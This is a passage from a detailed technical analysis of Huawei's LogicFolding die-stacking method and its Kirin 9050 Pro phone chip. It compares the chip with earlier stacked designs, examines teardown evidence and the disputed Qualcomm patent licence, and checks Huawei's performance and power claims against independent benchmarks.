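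Huawei also left high-power circuits unfolded to avoid concentrating heat, according to the July revision. Xu Songyu said his team had no tools, workflow or method when it began exploring the technique four years ago (王, 2026, *从回归到持续迭代*). Folding a whole chip gate by gate will need design software that is not yet finished.

### Logic

Huawei reported that LogicFolding shortened connections in a typical core of ordinary logic by about 20%, and some wires on critical paths by up to 70%, according to accounts of its September article by 财联社 and 李.

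The 20% is about what you would expect from the reduction in area. Huawei's comparison of its 2025 and 2026 performance cores shows the area falling by 37.5%, 经济观察报 reports. A square with 37.5% less area has sides 21% shorter, so wires that shrank in proportion would also be 21% shorter.

He's May paper gave a higher figure, about 30% less wire on "a representative processing core", but this may refer only to the wires that distribute the clock. Silicon Semiconductor's report on the keynote attributes the 30% to those wires, and the September article gives a similar 28% for clock wiring in one module. For the signal wires between gates, 20% is the safer figure.

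A path with 70% less wire isn't 70% faster, because wires cause only part of its delay. Suppose that wires account for a third of the delay on a 364-picosecond path, and that their delay falls in proportion to their length. Shortening them all by 70% would save 85 picoseconds, about twice what the step to 3.1GHz requires. Huawei's actual gain in frequency was just under 13%, which is plausible if the 70% applies only to the best cases and other paths soon limit the frequency.

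### Memory

Memory should be one of the best uses for folding. Processor caches are made of SRAM, a fast type of memory that stores each bit in a cell, a small circuit of transistors. To read a value from the grid of cells, the chip activates a row through a wire called a word line, and the bits travel out along the columns through wires called bit lines. Both kinds of wire run across the grid, and every cell attached to them adds capacitance.

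At the keynote, He Tingbo said that wiring and communication cause more than 70% of the delay in a modern one-megabit SRAM array, according to Silicon Semiconductor. Folding can shorten the word lines and bit lines and bring the array closer to its control circuits and to the core that uses the data. Huawei reports that this raised SRAM's operating frequency by over 40% and reduced the energy per bit, but it gives no percentage for the energy reduction.

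These two numbers are consistent. A 40% higher frequency means each access takes 29% less time. If wiring causes 70% of the delay and accounts for the whole saving, the wiring delay has to fall by about 41%. Halving the length of the important wires could achieve that even if their delay fell only in proportion to length. The comparison would be more useful if Huawei had given the size of the memory it tested and the voltage before and after.

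### The clock network

The clock signal has to reach every register at nearly the same moment. It spreads through a tree of wires, with amplifiers called clock buffers at the branches. Differences in arrival time, called skew, reduce the time available for useful work. If the clock reaches the receiving register 10 picoseconds early, the data has 10 picoseconds less to get there.

Folding places the registers in a smaller area, which shortens the clock branches. The September article reports that one processing module needed 28% less clock wiring and 19,000 clock buffers instead of 43,600. The May paper reports 25% less skew in its representative core. Removing thousands of buffers also saves power, because the clock keeps switching even when much of the data does not change.

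The number of buffers fell by 56%, twice the percentage for the wiring. Shorter wires alone may not explain such a large drop, and Huawei may have redesigned the tree in other ways. It also uses a separate technique to adjust clock skew after manufacturing. He Tingbo credits this adjustment alone with a performance gain of more than 5%, so shorter wires don't account for every improvement in the Kirin 9050 Pro's timing.

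### The on-chip network and analog circuits

A phone processor also has an internal network that carries data between its processor cores, graphics units, memory controllers and other large blocks. Its connections are wide bundles of parallel wires that cover long distances. Huawei built the main data path across both layers and reports that the path's footprint fell by 55% and the power supply became more stable.

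Laying half of a data path on top of the other half would by itself reduce the footprint by 50%. The rest of the 55% reduction may come from needing fewer repeaters or from a tidier layout. The 55% refers only to area, and He Tingbo gives no delay for this network, so it's unclear how much sooner the data arrives.

Analog circuits handle continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros, and phones need them for functions such as radio signals, sensors and power control. He's definition of LogicFolding includes analog circuits alongside digital ones and memory, but her May paper contains no example or measurement of a folded analog circuit.

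The case for folding analog circuits is also less obvious. Many depend on carefully matched components and low electrical noise, and a layer of fast-switching logic directly above them could add noise. But analog circuits often gain little from the newest process, so if the two wafers can come from different processes, as He Tingbo says, designers could put analog parts on the older, cheaper one.

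### Fifty million bonds, five million signals

Huawei says the Kirin 9050 series has more than 50 million hybrid bonds. Only 10 to 15% of the roughly 50 million connections carry signals, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026), which summarises Chinese press reports on the September article. That would be 5 to 7.5 million. In November, Huawei said there were more than 5 million effective signal connections, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026). The article by 王 refers to more than 50 million high-speed channels, which seems to confuse bonds with signals.

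The total number of bonds is almost exactly what a full grid would contain. Photographs published by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights show two dies of about 120.65 square millimetres each, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). A die of that size has room for about 54 million bonds spaced 1.5µm apart in both directions. Huawei therefore seems to have covered the whole surface with bonds, including areas where no signal needs to cross.

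Copper and the insulator around it wear down at different rates during polishing, so a surface with pads crowded in one place and missing from another would not come out flat. Manufacturers add extra pads to keep the pattern even, whether or not those pads connect anything.

Many other bonds probably carry power. The fastest core of the Kirin 9030 Pro draws 4.5 watts, or more than 4 amperes at about 1 volt. Spreading that current over thousands of small pads prevents any one of them from overheating and keeps the voltage steady. Some bonds may be spares, since He Tingbo mentions "smart redundancy" as a way to deal with faulty connections. The published figures do not show how many bonds serve each purpose.

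About one bond in ten carries a signal, and each bond has 60 gates beneath it, so a layer of logic has roughly one signal connection for every 600 gates. The connections are probably much denser around the folded critical paths and sparse elsewhere. Many of them may not link gates on the same path. According to IT之家, one of the two photographed dies holds the main logic and the other holds SRAM and caches. If so, much of the traffic between the layers would run between processors and their memory.

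## Had anyone stacked logic this way before?

Researchers worked out how to fold a processor about twenty years before Huawei sold one. Other companies have sold stacked processors since 2020, but they have mostly put logic above memory or input/output circuits, with connections much further apart than Huawei's.

### The folded Pentium 4

In *Die Stacking (3D) Microarchitecture* (2006), Bryan Black and colleagues at Intel simulated a Pentium 4 processor split across two stacked dies, but did not build it.

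The Pentium 4 was a good candidate for stacking because it divided the work on each instruction into a long series of steps, called pipeline stages, and spent some of that time only moving signals across the chip. In the worst case, data took at least one clock cycle to travel from the far edge of the cache to the furthest arithmetic unit. Black and colleagues eliminated the extra cycle by putting the cache directly above the arithmetic units. Across the whole processor, they removed about a quarter of the stages.

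They predicted that folding the chip would raise performance by 15% and cut power by 15%. The folded chip would run hotter, so they lowered its voltage until its peak temperature matched the flat chip's. At that voltage, it would still be 8% faster and use 34% less power.

Black and colleagues mostly stacked whole blocks, but other researchers split individual blocks across layers. In *Thermal Herding* (2007), Kiran Puttaswamy and Gabriel Loh of Georgia Tech simulated a four-layer processor that split every 64-bit number into four 16-bit pieces, one per layer. Many of the numbers in ordinary programs are small, so most of the activity would stay in the layer nearest the heat sink. Puttaswamy and Loh predicted a 48% higher clock frequency and 20% less power.

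LogicFolding most closely resembles a technique called block folding. Sung Kyu Lim, who compares Huawei's method to folding paper, worked on block folding for years. In *How to Reduce Power in 3D IC Designs* (2013), Moongon Jung, Lim and colleagues laid out a core of the OpenSPARC T2, a server processor with a publicly available design, on one layer and then on two. At the same speed, the two-layer version had 25.5% less wire, 30% fewer buffers and 21% lower power. They combined folding with three other techniques, so folding doesn't account for all of the gain.

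Huawei reports about 20% shorter connections in a typical core and a clock frequency 13% higher than the previous chip's, which is in line with this research. The power figures are harder to compare, mainly because the researchers compared flat and folded versions of the same design, whereas Huawei compared its new chip with the previous year's. Huawei's figure therefore includes every other improvement made in between. *Qualcomm zapłaci Huawei grube miliardy?* (Banasiak, 2026) reports that Huawei puts the CPU's power saving at up to 41% for the same performance, almost twice what Jung and colleagues found. That is not implausible, because the folded Pentium 4 saved 34% while also running faster, since a chip that is faster than it needs to be can run at a lower voltage.

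### What other companies built

Intel sold one of the first processors with stacked dies, Lakefield, in 2020. Intel used Foveros, its family of stacking methods, to put a die with five processor cores on top of one that mainly handled I/O, and joined the two with solder bumps. Lakefield appeared in only two consumer products before Intel withdrew it, according to Caixin's *Huawei’s Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026).

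AMD had more success with V-Cache, an extra die of cache memory that it announced in 2021 and began selling in 2022. AMD placed it over the part of the processor that already held cache, away from the hot cores. TSMC joins the dies with SoIC, a hybrid bonding process it offers as a service to chip designers, who decide what to stack.

AMD also used it for the MI350X, an AI accelerator from 2025. Its eight compute dies sit on two larger dies that hold cache and I/O circuits.

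The table compares these products with the Kirin 9050 Pro and with a test chip from Arm, the British processor designer. The last column shows how many connections would fit in a full grid at each pitch, though a real chip may use fewer.

| Design | What is stacked | Sold? | Pitch | Room for connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Lakefield, 2020 | Processor cores on I/O circuits | Yes | About 50µm | 400 |
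| Arm test chip, 2020 | Logic on logic | No | 5.76µm | 30,000 |
| AMD V-Cache, 2022 | Cache on a processor's own cache | Yes | 9µm | 12,000 |
| AMD MI350X, 2025 | Compute dies on cache and I/O | Yes | 9µm | 12,000 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro, 2026 | Logic and cache, divided between two dies | Yes | 1.5µm (Huawei's figure) | 440,000 |

Huawei's 1.5µm pitch leaves room for 36 times as many connections in the same area as AMD's 9µm pitch. At the transistor density of Huawei's chips, each bond would serve about 60 gates in one layer at 1.5µm, compared with more than 2,000 at 9µm. A 9µm pitch is fine for connecting a cache to a processor, because that connection needs a few wide bundles of wires, but it is much too coarse for splitting many individual paths between layers.

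Arm's chip is the closest of these precedents. Saurabh Sinha and colleagues described it in *A High-Density Logic-on-Logic 3DIC Design Using Face-to-Face Hybrid Wafer-Bonding on 12nm FinFET Process* (2020). They joined two wafers of logic face to face, as Huawei does, and ran an on-chip network across both layers. Arm built it to test the method and never sold it.

Chipmakers were also already bonding whole wafers in large numbers. Sony has used hybrid bonding since 2016 to join camera sensors to the circuits that read them, and the Chinese company YMTC joins wafers of memory cells to wafers of control circuits in its storage chips. These products repeat a simple pattern of cells millions of times, so they are easier to split between wafers than a processor. But they show that the bonding step could work in mass production, including in China, before Huawei applied it to logic.

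### Building the second layer in place

The most finely connected stacks are monolithic 3D chips, which manufacturers make by sequential integration, without bonding. Huawei rejected this method because of the heat.

A team led by Stanford University avoided the heat problem by using other materials for the upper layers. The bottom layer of its chip has ordinary silicon transistors, and the layers above have carbon nanotube transistors and memory cells that store data as changes in resistance. Everything above the silicon can be made at 415°C or less, according to trackr.live's *Two Ways to Go Vertical*. The American manufacturer SkyWater built the chip on a commercial production line, and the team presented it in December 2025.

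In hardware tests, the chip delivered about four times the throughput of a comparable flat chip. The team also reported a 12-fold gain in simulations of taller stacks. But the chip uses a 90nm and 130nm process, several generations older than SMIC's, and nobody has yet made carbon nanotube transistors behave consistently across large production wafers. The chip also mainly brings memory closer to logic, whereas Huawei says LogicFolding divides the logic itself.

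### "A decade" of stacking

After Huawei's May announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the industry had been stacking chips for a decade, Caixin reports. He granted that LogicFolding was a breakthrough for Huawei but saw no threat to TSMC. TSMC executives also described the approach as long-standing industry practice and pointed to 3DFabric, their company's set of stacking and packaging technologies.

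Chip stacking in general is not new. The name 3DFabric dates only from 2020, but it includes older methods such as CoWoS, which places dies side by side on a shared piece of silicon and has been in use since the early 2010s. However, neither CoWoS nor V-Cache splits a processor's logic between two layers, as LogicFolding does.

Stacking logic has been on company roadmaps for a very long time, said the analyst Ian Cutress, as quoted by Zafar. He thinks the new part is Huawei's claim to do it with hybrid bonds less than 2µm apart. TSMC and Intel plan to reach about 4µm, which would allow about a seventh as many connections in the same area as Huawei's 1.5µm. Researchers have discussed spacings of tens of nanometres, but Cutress warned that doing something once in a laboratory is very different from doing it ten million times in a factory.

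He said this before the Kirin 9050 Pro went on sale. Huawei is now selling a chip made this way, which resolves part of his doubt. It is less certain how much logic Huawei has stacked on other logic. A teardown showed that the lower die is mostly cache and I/O, according to Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. If so, the chip's overall arrangement is similar to the MI350X's, and the pitch is the clearer advance.

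### Why companies with EUV could wait

Companies that can buy TSMC's newest processes have had an easier way to fit in more transistors. TSMC advertised its N3 process as having up to 70% more logic density than N5 and using up to 30% less power at the same speed, on a single layer. Huawei gives a density gain of 53.5% for the Kirin 9050 Pro over its predecessor. The two density figures measure different things, but they are close enough to show why Apple or Qualcomm would choose N3. With N3, they didn't need a second wafer, a difficult bonding step or a layer of hot logic under another one.

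When these companies do stack dies, they have a good reason to put memory on one of them. SRAM has almost stopped shrinking, so cache gains little from an expensive new process. The SRAM cells in TSMC's N3E, a later version of N3, are the same size as those in N5. AMD makes the computing dies of the MI350X on a 3nm-class process and the cache and I/O dies below them on a 6nm-class one. If AMD had filled the lower dies with logic too, it would have had to pay for the newest process on both layers.

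For Huawei, stacking promised more than twice the density gain of the next step in SMIC's process, which Ahmad and Wagner estimate at only about 22%. Cutress similarly said that Huawei had decided to "pull one of the other threads a lot earlier than everybody else."

This head start may not last. TSMC's customers can also stack logic once it becomes worth the effort, and they would start with denser and more efficient transistors on both layers. In December 2024, Broadcom announced a platform for joining computing dies face to face. Fujitsu, one of its first customers, chose to put processor cores above cache, the same division that AMD uses.

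### The Qualcomm licence

On 5 October 2026, Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Licenses Patents on Huawei's LogicFolding Chip Tech* reported that Qualcomm had agreed to license the patents behind LogicFolding. Bloomberg wrote that the agreement helped to validate Huawei's chipmaking. The endorsement would have been notable because Qualcomm designs some of the world's best phone processors.

Qualcomm denied it the next day, telling 王, a reporter for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), that claims linking the agreement to LogicFolding were untrue. Qualcomm also rejected reports that it would pay Huawei more than it received. Downing's article repeated Bloomberg's claim on 7 October, after the denial.

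The agreement itself is real. According to the companies' announcement, carried in full in WebWire's *Huawei and Qualcomm Announce Broad Patent License Agreement*, each company licenses the other's patents in several fields, including 5G, computing, AI and networking. Qualcomm is also buying certain US patents from Huawei in computing, AI, networking and other technologies. Qualcomm told 王 that these patents do not concern cellular communications. The deal still needed regulatory approval when the companies announced it.

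The announcement does not mention LogicFolding, and the companies have not disclosed the price or the number of patents. Some reports gave a figure of $6.9 billion, but Banasiak explains that this is Huawei's estimate of the total value of its licensing agreements once the deal is complete.

A licence for "computing" patents could include some that cover stacked circuits, even if the companies never negotiated over LogicFolding. That might explain why the two accounts differ, though this is a guess and Qualcomm's denial is broad. The safest reading is that Qualcomm has licensed a large set of Huawei patents but has not endorsed LogicFolding.

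A confirmed licence would also have been weaker evidence of novelty than Bloomberg's report suggested. A patent can protect a narrow improvement, such as a particular arrangement of bonding pads, in a decades-old field. Large companies often license each other's whole portfolios to avoid lawsuits, without judging each invention. Qualcomm was also interested in stacked logic before Huawei's announcement. In 2013 it agreed to evaluate the French research institute CEA-Leti's method for building one layer of transistors on top of another.

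## What is inside the Kirin 9050 Pro?

Huawei unveiled the chip in Guangzhou on 7 September 2026, in the Mate XT 2, a tri-fold phone. Li and Ma (2026), in *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, call it the first brand-new Kirin launched with a flagship phone in six years, although Huawei had put several new Kirins on sale in between, starting with the 9000s in 2023.

The Mate 90 series followed on 1 October. Only the top models, the Mate 90 Pro Max and the Mate 90 RS, have the new chip. The standard Mate 90 uses the older Kirin 9030 and the Mate 90 Pro uses the Kirin 9035, according to IT之家. On 10 November, the Mate XT 2, Mate 90 Pro Max and Mate 90 RS were still the only phones with the new chip. 凤凰网科技 reported that day that Yu Chengdong, who runs Huawei's consumer device business, had promised more phones with it.

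Huawei advertises the Kirin 9050 Pro with the same density figures that He Tingbo's papers give for Kirin 2026. She still used the name Kirin 2026 on 4 September, three days before the launch.

Huawei also says that the chip contains no US-made components, according to Amir (2026), in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*. The claim covers the chip's parts but not the machines, materials and design software used to make them, and nobody can tell whose machines made a chip by opening it. Amir notes that Huawei declared its phones America-free in 2019 but later had to turn to Qualcomm for processors.

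### Two dies of equal size

The analysis firm Kurnal Insights published the first photographs of the bare silicon on 30 September. To take such pictures, analysts remove the package around a chip and strip away the wiring to expose the transistor layer. Individual transistors are too small to make out, but memory appears as repeating rectangles and logic as an irregular texture.

The photographs show two dies, each 11.13 by 10.84mm, or about 120.65 square millimetres. Wafer bonding requires dies of equal size, because every die on one wafer has to line up with a die on the other.

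The new chip takes up 14% less room in the phone than the Kirin 9030 Pro, which measures about 140 square millimetres, but its two dies together contain 72% more silicon. IT之家 instead compares it with the 122-square-millimetre Kirin 9030S, which has almost the same footprint. Huawei says it doubled the graphics processor's computing units and cache in this generation, which would have been difficult on a single die of the same size.

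Geekerwan, a Chinese channel that reviews phones and chips, had a laboratory slice a chip open and then rebuilt the interior as a 3D model. The results confirm that copper-to-copper hybrid bonds join the two dies, and that these bonds are much denser than those in AMD's V-Cache (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*).

Geekerwan also counted about 80,000 through-silicon vias (TSVs). They carry power and signals for both dies and run through the lower die to the substrate, the small board that connects the chip to the rest of the phone. There are more than 600 bonds for every TSV, by Huawei's count.

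Geekerwan estimates that the empty rings around the vias take up about 8% of the lower die's usable area, far more than Huawei's dimensions imply. If the whole die counts as usable, 8% is 9.7 square millimetres, or about 120 square micrometres for each of the 80,000 vias. A via and its ring at Huawei's stated upper limits need only about 16 square micrometres, so together they should occupy around 1% of the die. Huawei may have kept larger areas clear around groups of vias, or made the vias that carry power wider than its limit. Geekerwan's estimate could also be too high.

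### Which processes SMIC used

Geekerwan concluded that the upper die uses SMIC's N+3 process and the lower die uses the older N+2. The online analyst @Taog_1575 reached the same conclusion from Kurnal's photographs. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed it.

The surest way to identify a chip's manufacturing process is to measure the distances between gates and between wires. TechInsights did this for the previous-generation Kirin 9030 and reported in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that its structure and dimensions matched SMIC's N+3 process. As of early December 2026, neither TechInsights nor SemiAnalysis appears to have published a similar study of the Kirin 9050 Pro.

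The attribution is still plausible, since AMD also puts the MI350X's cache on an older process. But Bùi probably overrates N+2 by comparing it to TSMC's N6, because even N+3 is only slightly denser than N6.

If the lower die does use N+2, He Tingbo's statement that Huawei achieved its gains "at a fixed device node" is true of only one die. This hardly weakens her case, since using an older process for the lower die cannot explain the gains.

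The lower die also contains the input and output circuits and the phase-locked loops, which generate the chip's clock signals. Both include analog circuitry, so at least some of the chip's analog circuits are on the die made with the older process. These circuits may not be folded, because each could lie entirely within the lower die, but the clock signals have to cross the bonds to reach the registers on the upper die.

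### What shrank to 62.5%?

TechSoda's account of the July paper gives the new chip's "core die area" as 62.5% of the previous generation's, which seems to conflict with these measurements. If "core die area" meant the whole chip, each die would measure about 87.5 square millimetres, not 120.65.

The figure actually matches the 37.5% reduction that the Economic Observer reported for the performance core alone. Two more of Huawei's numbers support this reading. Power fell by 41% at equal performance, and power density, the power used per unit of area, fell by 5.6%, according to Electronics For You. All three numbers fit together exactly:

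0.59 / 0.625 = 0.944

Dividing the remaining power by the remaining area gives 94.4% of the old power density, a fall of 5.6%. Huawei's 41% figure is for the performance core, so the area figure must also be for that core.

"Area" here means the footprint seen from above. The core does not necessarily use less silicon than before, because some of its circuits are now on the other die.

### Folded logic, or cache under logic?

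Huawei compares the chip to a duplex apartment with logic units on both floors, connected by elevators. Liu Wei, of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Li and Ma that the chip was the first mass-produced flagship phone chip to "fully integrate" logic folding.

The teardowns suggest a less radical design. IT之家 and Downing both report that one die holds mainly cache. If so, the Kirin 9050 Pro could be just a finer version of AMD's V-Cache.

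But Geekerwan found that every major block spans both dies. The fastest processor core has most of its execution units, which carry out the calculations, on the upper die. Its L1 and L2 caches, the smallest and fastest, are on the lower die, directly beneath the load/store units that move data in and out of them. The graphics processor, the AI block, the image processor and the modem also span both dies, according to Bùi.

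The two accounts are compatible. Huawei seems to have split each block roughly into a computing part and a memory part, so the lower die is full of caches and also contains part of every block.

This is still a bigger change than V-Cache, which a processor could work without. A core depends on its L1 cache constantly and has to get data back within a few clock cycles, so placing that cache on another die only makes sense if the path between the dies is very short. The closest precedent is the folded Pentium 4 that Black and colleagues simulated.

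He Tingbo makes the stronger claim that Huawei divided the gates of selected critical paths between the layers. Whether the teardowns contradict her depends on which paths she means.

The path for loading a number from the L1 cache can easily be one of the slowest in a core. The signal starts at a register on the upper die and goes down to the cache, where gates select the right row of memory cells. The data then comes back up. This path has gates on both dies, so He Tingbo's description would be accurate for it even if every adder and multiplier were entirely on the upper die. In that case, the name LogicFolding would be a little misleading, since the technique would mostly fold the connections between logic and memory.

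A stronger form of folding would divide the logic itself, for example by putting half of an adder on each die. The teardowns show where the large blocks are, but a block can span two dies even if each calculation stays on one die.

Huawei's measurements are compatible with either version. If caches and their control circuits made up 37.5% of the old performance core, moving them to the lower die would by itself shrink the footprint to 62.5%. Dividing all the core's circuits evenly would have cut it to about 50%. With the caches moved, the remaining logic could also sit closer together, which would shorten its wires, as Huawei reports, without splitting any of the logic. The comparison is approximate because Huawei may have changed the core's design between generations.

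The number of signal connections is better evidence of fine division, but it isn't conclusive either. A wide link between a core and a cache might need about 1,000 wires (a round number for illustration). Huawei's 5 million signal connections would be enough for 5,000 such links, far more than the large caches of a phone chip could use. However, graphics and AI blocks also contain many small memories, each with its own connections, and moving all of those to the lower die would use many bonds.

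Huawei most likely put most of this first chip's computing on the upper die and its memory underneath, and divided a small amount of logic between them. The company says it left high-power circuits unfolded, and the execution units of a fast core are among the hottest circuits on the chip. Huawei's July paper also treats full folding as a later stage, to be reached over the next decade, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper, Highlighting LogicFolding Path*. A small amount of divided logic also fits the teardowns much better than Liu's "fully integrate" does.

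### What imaging could settle it

A first step would be to measure how much logic the lower die contains. TechInsights has done similar work on an older, single-layer chip in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9020 (Huawei Mate 70 Series, N+2) Floorplan Analysis*, which adds up the areas of logic, memory, I/O and analog circuits separately. If the same analysis found almost no logic on the lower die of the Kirin 9050 Pro apart from the circuits that control the memory, there could be little folding of the stronger kind. A large share of logic would leave the question open, because that logic might consist of complete units that work without the upper die.

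Analysts would have to trace individual wires to find logic paths divided between the two dies. They could choose a small area under the execution units, strip both dies one metal layer at a time and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. They could then follow the connections from gates on the upper die, through the bonds, to the circuits on the lower die. Huawei would have folded logic in the full sense if many of these connections led to ordinary gates that continue the same calculation, but would only have placed cache under logic if they all led to memory.

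The sample could be small, since a square 100µm on a side has room for about 4,400 bonds at Huawei's pitch. If 10 to 15% of them carry signals, as TrendForce (2026) reports, analysts would have roughly 440 to 670 connections to trace. They would need to repeat this in several places, because Huawei says it folded only selected paths. A cross-section like Geekerwan's cannot replace this tracing, because a single path's wires run in and out of the plane of the cut.

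## How fast and how efficient is the Kirin 9050 Pro?

The Kirin 9050 Pro's predecessor, the Kirin 9030 Pro, was slow for a 2025 flagship chip and even further behind in efficiency. According to Ahmad and Wagner, it performed about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier. Its 4.5-watt main core was slower than Apple's 1-watt efficiency core, which did 5.4 times as much integer (whole-number) work for the same energy.

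The main core of Apple's M1, a laptop chip from 2020, was 57% faster than the Kirin 9050 Pro's main core while drawing about as much power. Arm's C1 Ultra, a current core for Android phones, was twice as fast as the Kirin's. In one standard graphics test, Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 and MediaTek's Dimensity 9500 were about 2.5 times as fast as the Kirin. The Kirin's mid-sized and small cores also failed to hold their rated top clock speeds, and Ahmad and Wagner take this as a sign of limits on heat, power or stability.

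### What Huawei claims

At the launch, Huawei advertised a 42% gain in overall phone performance, Li and Ma reported. That figure compares the Mate XT 2 with the older Mate XTs, and Huawei credits software and cloud services as well as the chip, according to 凤凰网科技. For the Mate 90 Pro Max, which has the same chip, Huawei claims a 31% gain over the previous model. It also claims 27% for the standard Mate 90, IT之家 reports. That phone doesn't have the new chip, so we can learn very little about LogicFolding from these totals.

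The clock speed of the processor's fastest core rose by 13%, to 3.1GHz. Huawei says peak performance rose by 24% on a single core and by 52% with all cores working. If the single-core figure is right, the core must also do about 10% more work in each clock cycle, because 1.24 / 1.13 is about 1.10. Folding could be part of the reason, since a core waits fewer cycles for data when its cache is closer. But a redesigned core or a larger cache would have the same effect.

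Huawei also reports that power use fell by 66% for the neural processor (NPU, the block that runs AI models), by 58% for the graphics processor (GPU) and by 41% for the CPU's performance core. These savings apply when the new chip does the same amount of work as the old one, so a buyer can't get them in full alongside the full gain in speed.

### Outside tests of the processor cores

Geekerwan tested the chip in a Mate XT 2 with Geekbench 7, which scores a processor on common tasks, first on one core and then on all of them. 快科技 published the scores, and the table adds each chip's release year.

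| Chip | Year | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | 2025 | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2024 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 2023 | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | 1,596 | 6,802 |

Using all its cores, the Kirin 9050 Pro is 5% faster than the A17 Pro and reaches 81% of the A19 Pro's score. On a single core, it is slower than every other chip in the table except its predecessor, and the A19 Pro is 89% faster.

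In Geekbench 7, the Kirin 9050 Pro is 14% faster than the Kirin 9030 Pro on one core and 20% faster on all cores, well below Huawei's figures of 24% and 52%. The test probably understates the new chip's performance. Geekbench 7 does not yet properly support HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, so the system kept the fastest and mid-sized cores below their full clock speeds. The thin tri-fold phone used in the test is also hard to cool. 快科技 estimates that the chip's real performance is 10 to 15% higher than these scores.

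Adding 15% to the new chip's scores would raise the gains to 31% and 38%. The first is more than Huawei claims, so 15% is probably too generous for a single core. The second is still below 52%. Even if the new chip gained the full 15%, the three-year-old A17 Pro would be 31% faster on one core.

The chip does better with all cores working partly because Huawei changed the mix of cores. The Kirin 9030 Pro had one large core, four mid-sized ones and four small ones. Geekerwan found that the new chip has one large, six mid-sized and two small. Every core except the small ones can work on two threads (separate sequences of instructions) at once, so the chip can run 16 threads in total, two more than before. These changes would raise the all-core score on a flat chip too.

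DonanımHaber's *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max’in performansı hayal kırıklığı yarattı* gave a harsher assessment of the first Geekbench results from the Mate 90 Pro Max, calling them disappointing and placing the chip several generations behind its competitors. That assessment is fair for single-core performance.

### Three years behind Apple, or six?

The American research firm Bernstein estimates that Huawei's phone chips are about three years behind Apple's, down from about four in the previous generation, according to 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026). To narrow the gap by a year in one generation, Huawei had to make about two years' worth of Apple's progress. Bernstein calls this an underrated breakthrough and credits the chip's architecture.

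Bernstein also found that the Kirin 9050 Pro beats the A17 Pro in the multi-core part of Geekbench 6, an older version of the same test. Apple released the A17 Pro in September 2023, three years before Huawei's launch, so this comparison would suggest a three-year gap. Like Geekerwan, Bernstein measured a multi-core gain of about 20% over the Kirin 9030 Pro.

Bernstein puts the Kirin 9050 Pro about 30% behind Apple's newest chip, the A20 Pro, and on par with chips made on 4nm-class processes. The 30% probably refers to multi-core performance, because the Kirin's single-core score in Geekerwan's test was 47% below that of the older A19 Pro.

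The gap is much longer for single cores. The M1's main core was 57% faster than the Kirin 9030 Pro's. If Huawei has since gained the full 24% it claims, the M1's core, which Apple released in 2020, is still about 27% faster, which puts Huawei at least six years behind. Phone users notice single-core speed because much of the work of opening an app or loading a web page has to happen in sequence, so extra cores can't speed it up.

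### Graphics and games

The chip does much better in games. Geekerwan ran three demanding games on the Mate 90 Pro Max. *Genshin Impact* held a steady 60 frames per second at 890p resolution while the whole phone drew 4.2 watts. That is more efficient than some phones with the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 and close to the iPhone 17 Pro Max, which has the A19 Pro.

In *Wuthering Waves*, the phone had a much higher frame rate than the Mate 80 Pro Max and used less power. It also did better overall than some phones with the Dimensity 9500. In *Neverness to Everness*, it gained more than 10 frames per second while using about 0.4 watts more power. That brought it almost level with phones that use the Dimensity 9500 or the Snapdragon 8 Elite.

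These results are good, but they are better evidence of efficiency than of top speed, because a game capped at 60 frames per second runs the same on a chip that could manage 100. *Wuthering Waves* also runs at only 648p on the Mate 90 Pro Max, with about half as many pixels as at 890p, so a competing phone at a higher resolution has to do more work per frame. However, some games do not yet support features such as ray tracing and upscaling on the new chip, and Geekerwan expects better results once they do.

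Geekerwan also found that the chip beats Google's Tensor G6 in multi-core speed and graphics efficiency, although TSMC makes the Tensor on N3P, one of its 3nm-class processes. Geekerwan concludes that the Kirin now matches its competitors' N3P flagships in general. That goes too far, because the A19 Pro is also an N3P chip and the Kirin doesn't match it.

Published figures for the gain in peak graphics speed differ widely. *麒麟9050Pro正式发布，意味着什么？* (前HR随笔, 2026), a commentary on the launch, reports that Huawei's new GPU renders 142% faster than the old one, while Bernstein puts the gain at 39%. Both are possible for a GPU with twice as many computing units, depending on the test and on how fast the units run. If the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 was about 2.5 times as fast as the Kirin 9030 Pro, a gain of 142% would bring Huawei almost level with it, whereas 39% would leave the Snapdragon 80% faster.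 The game results are consistent with a gain between these two figures.

Battery life is harder to infer from these figures. The 4.2 watts the phone draws in *Genshin Impact* include the screen, memory and radio, so a 58% saving in GPU power reduces the total by much less.

### Where the CPU's 41% comes from

A processor spends most of its power charging and discharging its wires and transistors. Engineers estimate this dynamic power as

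P = C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance that the circuits charge in an average clock cycle, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Because the voltage is squared, a small reduction in voltage cuts power by a larger percentage.

In Huawei's equal-performance test, the CPU core's voltage fell from 1.1V to 0.9V, TechSoda reports. The effect on power is

(0.9 / 1.1)² = 0.67

so the lower voltage saves 33% by itself. Huawei reports a total saving of 41%, which leaves 59% of the old power. Dividing 0.59 by 0.67 gives 0.88, so everything else, including capacitance and frequency, accounts for a further reduction of only 12%.

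How much of this 12% comes from shorter wires depends on the clock speed in the test. If the new core ran at the old core's 2.75GHz, the whole 12% could come from the wires' lower capacitance. If the new core really does 10% more work per cycle, it could match the old core's performance at a clock about 9% slower, and lower capacitance would then account for only about 3 of the 12 percentage points.

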